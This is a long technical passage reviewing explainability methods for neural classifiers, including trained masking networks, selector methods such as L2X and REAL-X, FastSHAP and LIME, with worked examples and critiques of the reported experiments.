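Training requires a differentiable classifier and labelled pictures that resemble the ones the user wants explained. A network trained on ordinary photographs may produce a poor mask for an X-ray or a drawing, and nothing in its output shows that the mask is poor. An optimised mask avoids this problem because the search runs the classifier on the picture being explained.

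Cooper and colleagues complain that training a new masking network for each classifier roughly doubles the work of choosing an architecture and settings. They add that it could tempt developers to tune the explainer until its maps look sensible to people, regardless of what the classifier does.

Training a masking network saves computation only when there are many pictures to explain. Each pass through 250,000 training pictures takes up to 500,000 runs of the classifier, about as many as optimising 1,700 masks for 300 steps each, not counting the masking network's own computation. But training may need far fewer pictures. Phang and colleagues trained a simpler network on ten pictures per class, and its localisation error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training. Their network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, which probably makes the task easier but requires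 more access to the classifier.

### The objection that the explainer adds its own knowledge

The masking network's encoder has already learned to recognise all the ImageNet classes, so the network can outline a dog in a picture without any information about how another classifier recognises dogs. The masks may therefore show what the masking network has learned about objects rather than what the classifier uses. One reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's NIPS 2017 paper raised this concern after reading their reply to the first round of comments. The reply suggested a strong dependence on the masking network, and the reviewer could no longer tell which network's saliency the maps showed.

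Some results suggest that the classifier influences the masks. Dabkowski and Gal used the same design for all three classifiers, but the masks for AlexNet were stronger and slightly larger than the others. They suggest that AlexNet, the weakest of the three, needs more evidence. For "ski" and "bearskin", the masks extend beyond the object to its surroundings, which would not be expected from a network that only outlined objects. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean either that the classifiers use similar evidence or that the shared encoder dominates the result.

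Running the classifier on the masked picture exposes some errors in the mask. If a classifier recognises polar bears only by the snow, a mask that marks the bear will fail, because the classifier gives the bear alone a low score and the snow alone a high one. A mask that marks too much is harder to detect. If the classifier uses only a dog's head but the mask marks the whole dog, the score stays high when only the marked region is kept and drops when that region is removed. The mask passes both checks, and the user wrongly concludes that the legs matter. The area penalty discourages oversized masks during training but does not guarantee the smallest region for any particular picture.

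Training with false labels creates another problem, because step 3 does not use the classifier. Suppose the snow-dependent classifier gives "polar bear" a high score for an empty snowfield. If "polar bear" is then used as a false label for this picture, training rewards a blank mask, even though a faithful explanation should mark the snow. A blank mask is therefore good evidence that the masking network did not find the class, but weak evidence that the classifier found no support for it. This matters most for wrong predictions, which are often the ones users want explained.

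### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Dabkowski and Gal address the concern about the encoder with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. They replaced the pre-trained ResNet-50 encoder with a small one that started from random weights, and trained the masking network for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The classifier was a FitNet, a compact network with 92% validation accuracy. The masks were easy to interpret, and Dabkowski and Gal say a person could recognise the objects after masking. They conclude that the method doesn't need a pre-trained network, which might add its own biases, and that the encoder in the main experiments only speeds up training.

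The experiment shows that the method can work without prior knowledge of objects. It doesn't show that the ImageNet masks are free of it, because Dabkowski and Gal didn't compare a pre-trained encoder with a randomly initialised one for the same classifier. A network that starts from random weights can also learn about objects during training, since each picture comes with its correct label and the false labels reward the network for recognising when a class is absent. They judged the masks by whether people could recognise the objects in them, and a network that only outlined objects would do well on that test.

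Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge in their conclusion that the masking network may have biases of its own, but say that, according to their metrics, these do not seem to affect how well it finds biases in other classifiers. Those metrics measure how well a box fits the object and whether the classifier recognises a crop. They do not test whether the network can find a bias deliberately put into a classifier.

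### Masks that are not meant to explain one classifier

Żołna and colleagues deliberately remove the link to a particular classifier. They look for all the evidence that any classifier could use, and train the classifier and the masking network together:

1. Update the classifier so that it recognises both intact pictures and pictures with the marked region removed. This pushes it to find evidence that the mask has missed.
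2. Add the updated classifier to a pool of earlier versions.
3. Draw a classifier from the pool and update the masking network to make that classifier as uncertain as possible about the picture without the marked region, subject to a penalty on the region's size.
4. Repeat, discarding some old versions to keep the pool small.

The resulting masks had a localisation error of 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for their baseline with a fixed classifier and 36.7% for Dabkowski and Gal's best network. The 0.6-point difference between the two networks is too small to matter, because Żołna and colleagues found that the resizing method alone can change the error by that much. Dabkowski and Gal's network also received the correct class name, which Żołna and colleagues' network did not.

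A method that does not try to explain any one classifier therefore locates objects about as well as one that does. Low localisation error cannot show that a mask is faithful to its classifier, and most of the measured evidence for Dabkowski and Gal's masks comes from localisation. This does not show that their masks are unfaithful, since two methods can mark the same region for different reasons. Phang and colleagues call the two approaches fundamentally different notions of saliency, and warn that masks trained with a changing pool of classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. In their comparison, these masks had a localisation error of 35.8%, against 39.7% for masks trained with a fixed classifier.

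In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues trained the whole system on only 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on all of them. The localisation error was between 38.7% and 39.5% on groups of classes used in training, and between 39.5% and 43.1% on groups that neither the classifier nor the masking network had been trained on. The masking network had learned to find objects in general, without information about their class. This makes the objection to trained explainers more credible, although Żołna and colleagues' network, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's, takes no class name as input.

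A sanity check from other research randomises the classifier's weights layer by layer and compares the new maps with the old ones. If the maps stay the same, they cannot depend on what the classifier has learned. Phang and colleagues found that their maps changed as they randomised more layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, and scrambled activations would change its output whatever the masking network had learned. Dabkowski and Gal's network does not use the classifier after training, so if it had a separate encoder, randomising the classifier would not change its masks at all. A fair test would require training a new masking network for each altered classifier.

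Żołna and colleagues describe an imaginary dataset that would suit such a test. Each picture contains two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left half, and another, equally accurate, uses only the right. A faithful masking network for the left-hand classifier should mark only the left copy, because the right one has no effect on the score. If it marked both, the mask would reflect what the masking network had learned about the object rather than what the classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal's objective favours the correct mask, since including the right-hand copy adds area without improving either score, but they did not test whether the trained network finds it.

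## Later trained explainers and the risk that the mask encodes the answer

After 2017, researchers simplified the masking network, extended it to produce masks for every class at once, and adapted it to DNA sequences. Others trained a second predictor alongside the network that chooses what to keep. This joint training has a serious flaw, because the choosing network can learn to signal the answer through the positions of the pixels it keeps, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

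### Which parts of the recipe matter

Phang and colleagues varied one part of the masking network at a time and found that preservation and deletion worked better together than either did alone. The best deletion term in this combination maximised entropy, so it rewarded masks when removing the region they selected left the classifier's probability spread evenly over all classes. Unlike a term that only lowers the probability of the correct class, it does not reward making the classifier confident of another class.

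The choice of classifier layers made a larger difference. The localisation error was 48.2% with activations from only the first of ResNet-50's five blocks and 37.9% with activations from only the last. The deeper layers seem to contain most of the information about where the object is. Filling the removed region with generated content did not help localisation when the classifier was fixed. The error was 36.2% with blur and more than 39% with either of two generators.

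The network trained on ten pictures per class had an error only 0.7 points higher than one trained on the full set for the same number of steps, so most of its gap to the fully trained network came from shorter training. Training on 10 pictures from each of 1,000 classes also worked better than training on 125 from each of 100, so variety mattered more than quantity. These figures are for the version whose classifier keeps training, so they are only indirect evidence about explaining a fixed classifier.

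### Masks for every class at once

Dabkowski and Gal's network needs the name of a class before it can produce a mask. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network called the Explainer that outputs one mask per class in a single pass. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the Explainer on a picture to get a mask for every class.
2. Combine the masks of all classes present in the picture by taking the highest value at each pixel. This gives the target mask. Combine the masks of all absent classes in the same way.
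3. Run the frozen classifier on the picture multiplied by the target mask, and again on the picture with that region removed.
4. Update the Explainer to make the first prediction correct and the second as uncertain as possible, with penalties on the area and roughness of both combined masks.

An extra area term sets a lower and an upper limit on the mask area for each class present. Suppose a picture has ten pixels and the limits are 20% and 50%. The mask values are sorted from highest to lowest, and the term penalises the first two for falling below 1 and the last five for rising above 0, but not the three in between. Because of the lower limit, the Explainer isn't trained to find the smallest sufficient region, which could be a single eye.

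Stalder and colleagues tested whether each mask was specific to its class. They used VOC-2007, a dataset with 20 classes in which one picture can show several objects. The classifier, VGG-16, gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% on intact pictures containing cats. The table shows the probability it gave "cat" after the same pictures were masked.

| Method | With the "cat" mask | With the "dog" mask |
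|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.6% | 59.2% |

The last row is a weak test of the 2017 method, because Stalder and colleagues used only its loss and trained their own network with it. The Explainer's advantage also comes partly from how they trained it. A probability of 6.3% is close to the 5% that a completely uncertain classifier would give each of 20 classes, so the "dog" masks on these pictures must be nearly blank. Training encourages this, because step 2 uses the picture's labels to decide which masks should be empty. If the classifier wrongly sees evidence for a dog in a cat picture, training does little to make the Explainer mark it. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that using the labels this way assumes a classifier that performs very well on the training set.

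They also compared the masks with outlines of the objects. For VGG-16 on VOC-2007, 74.6% of pixel values agreed with the outlines, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50 on COCO-2014, a larger dataset, 65.3% agreed, less than the 70.4% for a blank mask. Whether the method localises objects better therefore depends on the dataset and classifier.

### From pixels to tokens

The input to a text or DNA classifier is a series of tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by a fraction. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the mask to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the classifier. A mask value of 0.25 multiplies every number in the list by 0.25, so gradients can still pass through the mask.

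Berman and colleagues present the method as suitable for text but tested it only on DNA. Their classifier assigns each sequence of 1,500 bases to one of four superkingdoms (such as bacteria), one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
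| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Masked with the inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Rounded mask, inverted | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The masks clearly separate more useful tokens from less useful ones, but they are not very selective. Their average value is 0.73, so the inverted masks keep much less of the sequence, and there is no comparison with random masks of the same size. Rounding the masks also removes much of the accuracy. An embedding scaled down by the mask still points in the same direction, so the classifier may still use tokens that the mask appears to hide. If so, a reader who treats every value below 0.5 as irrelevant would be misled.

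Berman and colleagues checked whether the gaps left by masking had caused the result. They extracted the kept and removed stretches and classified each one separately. Superkingdom accuracy was 70.0% for the kept stretches and 47.1% for the removed ones.

The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train, then 20 minutes to produce masks for 103,638 sequences. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each taxonomic rank, which would come to 31 days per rank without parallel processing.

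### Selector networks

The Explainer scores its masks with the classifier it explains. Selector methods instead use a second predictor, which predicts the answer using only the input features that the selector keeps.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced this approach as L2X. They look for the k features with the highest mutual information with the classifier's output, meaning the features that remove the most uncertainty about it. Calculating this exactly requires the probability of each class given only those features, which an ordinary classifier cannot provide. L2X therefore trains a predictor g to estimate it, and maximises the average of

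Σ_y P(y | x) · log g(y | kept part of x),

where P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y on the full input. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, a predictor that answers 0.8 and 0.2 scores −0.36. An exact match scores −0.33, the maximum.

The classifier stays fixed, but it only supplies the probabilities for the predictor to imitate and never receives a masked input. Covert and colleagues point out that the predictor is in effect a surrogate for the classifier, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes it similarly. Keeping the classifier fixed therefore doesn't prevent the mask from encoding the answer if the predictor can adapt to the selector.

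### Making a discrete choice trainable

Backpropagation cannot train a selector through a hard choice of pixels. A tiny change in the selector's weights usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the slope is zero, and occasionally switches it to another pixel, so the score jumps. Chen and colleagues use a continuous relaxation called the Gumbel-softmax:

1. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i.
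2. For each feature, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute the noise G_i = −log(−log u_i).
3. Add G_i to log p_i. Choosing the feature with the highest total would select feature i with probability exactly p_i.
4. Instead of choosing one, give every feature a share: C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the shares are to a hard choice. For example, if three pixels have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise values 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the second pixel has the highest total. At τ = 1, the shares are 0.38, 0.51 and 0.10. At τ = 0.1, the value L2X uses, they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0, which is nearly a hard choice but still changes smoothly with the probabilities.

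To keep k features, L2X makes k such draws and takes the highest share for each feature. The draws can overlap, so it may keep fewer than k. After training, it uses no noise and returns the k features with the largest weights.

INVASE, another selector method from 2018, decides separately whether to keep each feature and penalises the number it keeps. That number can therefore vary between inputs, whereas L2X fixes it in advance as k. INVASE keeps the choices discrete and estimates gradients from the scores of sampled masks, which makes training slow.

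### How a selector can encode the answer

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn together to distinguish cats from dogs. The selector receives the whole image, so it can identify the animal. It then keeps one background pixel at the left edge for every cat and one at the right edge for every dog. The predictor learns to output "cat" when the pixel is on the left and "dog" when it is on the right. Its predictions are perfect, although neither pixel contains any evidence about which animal is in the image.

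This solution has a lower loss than a mask that keeps the pixels showing the animal. Suppose each kept pixel adds 0.0001 to the loss and the predictor needs 2,000 pixels of the animal to reach a probability of 0.95. A mask that keeps those pixels has a loss of 0.25, with 0.05 from the prediction and 0.20 from the pixels. The position code has a loss of only 0.0001.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is a general problem. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best jointly trained selector that is penalized for each feature it keeps will keep at most one. They also observed the problem in practice on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where L2X identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy after keeping one pixel out of 784.

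Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. The selector can keep the scan after an abnormal blood test and the X-ray after a normal one. The predictor can infer the blood result from which image it receives, so the explanation leaves out the test for every patient.

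### A predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code by training the predictor on masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. The selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which this predictor gives the right answer. In the cat and dog example, the left pixel is present in about half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures, so its presence doesn't indicate which animal is shown. The predictor therefore gives each animal a probability of 0.5, which raises the prediction loss of the position code from 0 to 0.69 and makes the honest mask, at 0.25, the better choice.

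To detect encoding in other methods, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, in the same way. The table gives the MNIST results. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimiser but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
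| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The result for L2X is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is more useful, because it isolates the effect of joint training. But EVAL-X favours REAL-X to some extent, since EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor learn from the same kind of random masks.

Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but a radiologist cannot tell which pixels a network used.

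Random masks also have a drawback, because they don't train the predictor on inputs with very few pixels. On a 784-pixel picture, they keep about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 350. If the selector keeps only 50, the predictor has to classify an input unlike any in its training.

### Random replacement values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, object that REAL-X's predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Their method, also called Hide&Seek, instead keeps joint training but replaces removed features with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily detect which ones are missing.

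Their example is a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20 °C and on iced drink sales above it. If a removed temperature is always replaced with 0, the selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can treat a 0 as "warm". The predictions stay perfect, but the explanations for those days omit the temperature. Ellinson and colleagues prove that when only the range of a feature matters, such a code can omit the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. For a feature that is equally often above and below the threshold, this is half the time.

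They tested the prediction on three artificial datasets with such a switch. The table's middle columns give the range of median results across the datasets.

| Method | Important features found | Selected features that are unimportant | Switch found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 44–53% | 47–65% | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | 83–90% | 1–9% | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| REAL-X | 88–98% | 4–15% | 100% | 76 seconds |
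| Hide&Seek | 97–99% | 3–4% | 100% | 5 seconds |

INVASE misses the switch almost exactly as often as the theory allows. Correcting only those misses would have raised the share of important features it found to over 99%, so encoding explains nearly all of its shortfall. The figures for L2X are less reliable. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X recovered 79% to 81% of the important features on the same three datasets, which suggests that its results depend heavily on tuning.

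Hide&Seek did less well on real credit-card records with artificial labels. It still had the best balance of correct and false selections in all three datasets with a switch, but in one without a switch it found only 67% of the important features and 26% of its selections were wrong, while INVASE made no errors.

Ellinson and colleagues say that encoding is theoretically impossible if each feature is either fully kept or fully replaced, and the replacements are drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones. This seems too strong, because the selector can choose features based on their values. Suppose every picture has 100 specks that are black or white at random, whatever the animal. The selector keeps the white specks for cats and the black ones for dogs, and random values replace the rest. About 75 specks are then white in a cat picture and 25 in a dog picture,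 so the predictor can identify the animal from the specks. This code requires keeping about 50 features, so a strong penalty on the number kept may prevent it. REAL-X's predictor would not learn the code, because it is trained with random masks, which make the colour of the specks uninformative.

Hide&Seek also uses partial masks and draws each replacement independently of the other features, so even the conditions of the claimed guarantee do not hold in practice. The experimental evidence is better, since the method still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time when the correlation between features was as high as 0.9.

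### What can go wrong with a frozen classifier

A masking network trained against a frozen classifier cannot create a new code in which a pixel's position indicates the class. The classifier learned from intact pictures, and its weights do not change, so it can't learn that a pixel on the left means "cat". This rules out such a code for both Dabkowski and Gal's network and the Explainer.

The network can still exploit the classifier's existing responses. It can produce adversarial artefacts, or cut out a bird-shaped region whose outline itself suggests "bird". Jethani and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing Dabkowski and Gal's method among those that avoid a jointly trained predictor but have to rely on the classifier's outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

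A mask for a frozen classifier can also omit a switch, but for a different reason. If a fixed model of the café receives 0 °C whenever the temperature is missing, it uses its cold-weather rule. On a cold day, hiding the temperature does not change the prediction, so the smallest mask leaves it out. On a warm day, the mask has to keep the temperature. Varying the replacement temperature reduces this problem, because some values will trigger the wrong rule.

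Żołna and colleagues keep training the classifier on masked pictures, so it could learn a code in which the mask's shape signals the class. Their objective discourages this because it rewards the masking network when the classifier is uncertain about what remains. Phang and colleagues also reward correct classification of the kept region, which gives the two networks a shared goal that a code could serve. One of their tests gives some evidence against such a code. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures and trained new classifiers on the result. If the masks had clearly encoded the class, the new classifiers could have learned to read it from the pattern of the holes, but accuracy fell steeply.

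### Networks that output Shapley values

Some trained explainers output a number for each feature instead of a mask. Their usual target is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a total among players according to what each one adds. Write v(S) for the classifier's score when only the features in S are present. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the value of feature i among n features as

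φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i added) − v(S)),

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This is the average rise in the score when i joins the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

In the photograph of two dogs, the score is 0.95 if either dog is visible and 0.001 if neither is. The first dog added raises the score by 0.949 and the second by nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4745. If the classifier needs both the violin and the bow, the first one added leaves the score at 0.001 and the second raises it to 0.95, so each again has a value of 0.4745. Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they don't show how much of the picture is enough. A smallest sufficient region does, because it contains only one dog but both the violin and the bow.

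In *FastSHAP* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert trained a network to output all the Shapley values in one forward pass, without needing the correct values for training. For a random set of features S, the loss is the squared difference between the sum of the network's outputs for that set and the actual change in score, v(S) − v(∅). The outputs for all features must add up to the total change. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) explains that FastSHAP either adjusts the outputs to meet this condition or penalises the gap.

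For the two dogs, outputs of 0.6245 and 0.3245 add up to the right total, but their squared error over the two single-dog sets is 0.495. Equal outputs of 0.4745 reduce the error to 0.450, the lowest possible with that total.

Training on random sets also prevents the position code, because FastSHAP's outputs have to predict the score for sets that the network did not choose. By contrast, a network that outputs a separate linear model for each input could put the answer in the constant term and set every weight to zero, a version of the encoding problem that Jethani and colleagues warn about in the REAL-X paper. FastSHAP's values still depend on how v(S) treats missing features, so unfamiliar inputs remain a problem.

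The FastSHAP researchers report accurate estimates and a speedup of orders of magnitude over methods that start afresh for each input. As with a masking network, the time saved has to make up for the time spent on training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does more of the computation in advance. It computes Shapley estimates for a set of texts by repeated sampling, then trains a language model to reproduce them with a squared-error loss. The trained model explains a new text in one pass, without running the classifier. Random errors in the training estimates should largely average out, but the model will reproduce any systematic error.

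*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends one-pass estimation to neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as a physical system's initial state to a later state. It trains the explainer on grids of several resolutions so that the explainer does not depend on any particular grid.

Researchers also continue to improve methods that estimate the values separately for each input. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the odd component of v, the part that changes sign when the kept and removed features swap places, because the rest of v has no effect on the Shapley values. The two dogs and the violin with its bow have the same odd component, apart from a constant, so no method that estimates Shapley values can distinguish them.

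## Fitting a simple surrogate model with LIME

Unlike a masking network, LIME doesn't have to be trained before it can explain a prediction. It fits a new linear model for each prediction and needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

### Interpretable features

The features in a LIME explanation need not be the ones the classifier uses. A text classifier may work on embeddings and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel, and neither would mean much to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues instead describe the input with a list z of zeros and ones. For a text, each entry shows whether a particular word is present. For an image, it shows whether a particular superpixel is visible (1) or greyed out (0). A list of all ones represents the original input.

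The LIME paper's first example is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the prediction.

The explanation has to be short enough to read and has to match the classifier's behaviour near the input, a property Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They do not require it to match everywhere, because a model simple enough to read can rarely copy a complex classifier on all inputs, and a word that matters in one review may be irrelevant in most others.

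### Sampling, weighting and fitting

Write f(z) for the classifier's score on the altered input that z describes. The surrogate is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

with one weight for each of the d words or superpixels. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum covers the sampled inputs and at most K of the weights w₁ to w_d may differ from zero. The proximity kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes an altered input count for less as its distance D from the original grows. The kernel width σ sets how fast this happens. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images. Their general formula also allows other surrogates, such as shallow decision trees, but they test only linear ones.

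The procedure has the following steps:

1. Draw at random how many features to keep, then draw which ones.
2. Build the altered text or image, run the classifier on it and record the score for the class of interest.
3. Calculate the sample's weight π(z).
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are N samples. Most of the paper's experiments use N = 15,000.
5. Select K features with the lasso.
6. Fit the weights of those K features by weighted least squares, and show them to the user.

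The lasso is a regression that adds a penalty, λ · Σ|w_i|, to the squared error. A large enough λ makes every weight zero. As λ falls, features enter the model roughly one at a time, starting with the one that correlates best with the scores, and LIME stops when K have entered. Trying every selection would take far too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, and the separate least-squares fit removes this shrinkage. Both fits treat the classifier's scores as fixed numbers, so neither requires the classifier's gradients.

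LIME explains each class separately. For one picture, the Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a surrogate for each of these three classes with K = 10 and displayed the superpixels with positive weights. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" included its fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook it for an electric one.

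### A fit with two words

Suppose the classifier gives a two-word text a score of 0.9. The score is 0.8 with only the first word, 0.3 with only the second and 0.0 with neither. The table shows two surrogates fitted to these four samples, one with equal weight on all of them and the other with no weight on the empty text.

| Words kept | Classifier's score | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate ignoring the empty text |
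|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| First only | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.70 for the first word and 0.20 for the second. Adding the first word raises the score by 0.6 when the second is present and by 0.8 when it is absent, and 0.70 is the average of the two. Leaving out the empty text changes the coefficients to 0.60 and 0.10, which are the drops in score from deleting one word at a time. The first word therefore seems 3.5 times as important as the second when the fit includes the empty text, and six times as important when it doesn't.

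Both results are correct least-squares fits to the same classifier. They differ because the effect of each word depends on the other, while a linear model has to give each word a single weight. The kernel determines which inputs count most in setting that weight, so the explanation depends on the choice of kernel.

The limit K can also change the coefficients. With K = 1, LIME keeps only the first word. Its coefficient stays at 0.70 when all four samples have equal weight, but falls from 0.60 to 0.55 when the empty text is left out and the other three have equal weight.

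### How the software differs from the paper

Many users run LIME with the default settings of its public software, which differ from those in the 2016 paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the text version.

| Setting | 2016 paper | Software for images | Software for text |
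|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random number of features kept | Each superpixel kept with probability ½ | Random number of words removed |
| Replacement | Grey, for superpixels | Average colour of the superpixel | Word deleted wherever it occurs |
| Distance | Euclidean for images, cosine for text | Cosine | Cosine |
| Fit | Lasso, then least squares | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |
| Samples | 5,000 or 15,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

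Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them all a little but does not set any to exactly zero. The image version then highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually the top five. Feature selection is optional, and both analyses leave it out.

In the software, a sample's weight depends only on the fraction t of features that are missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²),

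with a default width ν of 0.25. The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the features are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine-tenths are missing. For the two-word text, the four samples have weights of 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.0003, so the default kernel gives almost exactly 0.60 and 0.10.

For images, samples "near the input" can differ a lot from it. If a picture has 60 superpixels and the software keeps each with probability ½, more than 99% of the samples are missing between a third and two-thirds of them. The surrogate therefore mostly describes how the classifier scores images with large parts missing.

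### Picking representative examples

One explanation shows little about the classifier as a whole, and few users have time to read hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose SP-LIME, which selects B examples whose explanations cover the important features without repeating one another. (SP stands for submodular pick, after the mathematical property that makes the selection tractable.)

SP-LIME first explains every candidate example and records the absolute weight W_ij of feature j in example i. The importance of feature j across the dataset is I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij). The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME adds the example that increases coverage most and repeats this until it has B examples.

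For instance, suppose two newsgroup posts both have "host" and "posting" in their explanations, with weights of 0.45 and 0.40 in one post and 0.36 and 0.24 in the other. A third post has only "church", with a weight of 0.25. The importances are √(0.45 + 0.36) = 0.9 for "host", √(0.40 + 0.24) = 0.8 for "posting" and √0.25 = 0.5 for "church". Either of the first two posts covers a total importance of 1.7. Once SP-LIME has picked one of them, the other would add no coverage, so SP-LIME picks the "church" post next.

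Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. The method works for words because the same word can occur in many texts. Superpixels do not correspond across images in this way, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave open how to select images.

### Experiments with transparent models and simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a classifier uses. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review. These words can be read directly from the classifier, so LIME's explanations can be checked against them. With K = 10, LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average for both classifiers and both datasets.

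A greedy method that removed one word after another did substantially worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME avoids this problem because its samples remove many words at once. The result is solid evidence that LIME can find relevant words, but the test favors LIME because the classifiers used the same features as the explanations. The test also checks only which words LIME selects, not their weights.

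Another test simulated a choice between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. The two forests in each pair differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy and by at least 5 points in test accuracy. A simulated user distrusted every artificial word in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did, and SP-LIME worked best. Unlike a real user, however, the simulated user already knew which words were artificial.

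### Experiments with people

The studies with people used posts from an online newsgroup collection, which a classifier labeled as about Christianity or atheism. The collection contains misleading clues. For example, the word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many such words. To measure how well each classifier worked on new material, they collected 819 web pages for each class.

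| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation. A group of 100 people saw each combination of explanation method and method of selecting posts. All the combinations helped people identify the better classifier, but LIME did better than the greedy explanations, and SP-LIME's selection did much better than a random one.

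In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people took part in the first round. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which gave 250 classifiers after the third round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and more so with SP-LIME than with randomly selected posts. Each person took 3.6 minutes on average. With SP-LIME, participants removed about 200 words along each path through the three rounds, and at least half of the participants chose 174 of them. No group removed words without seeing explanations, so the study does not measure how much of the improvement depended on LIME.

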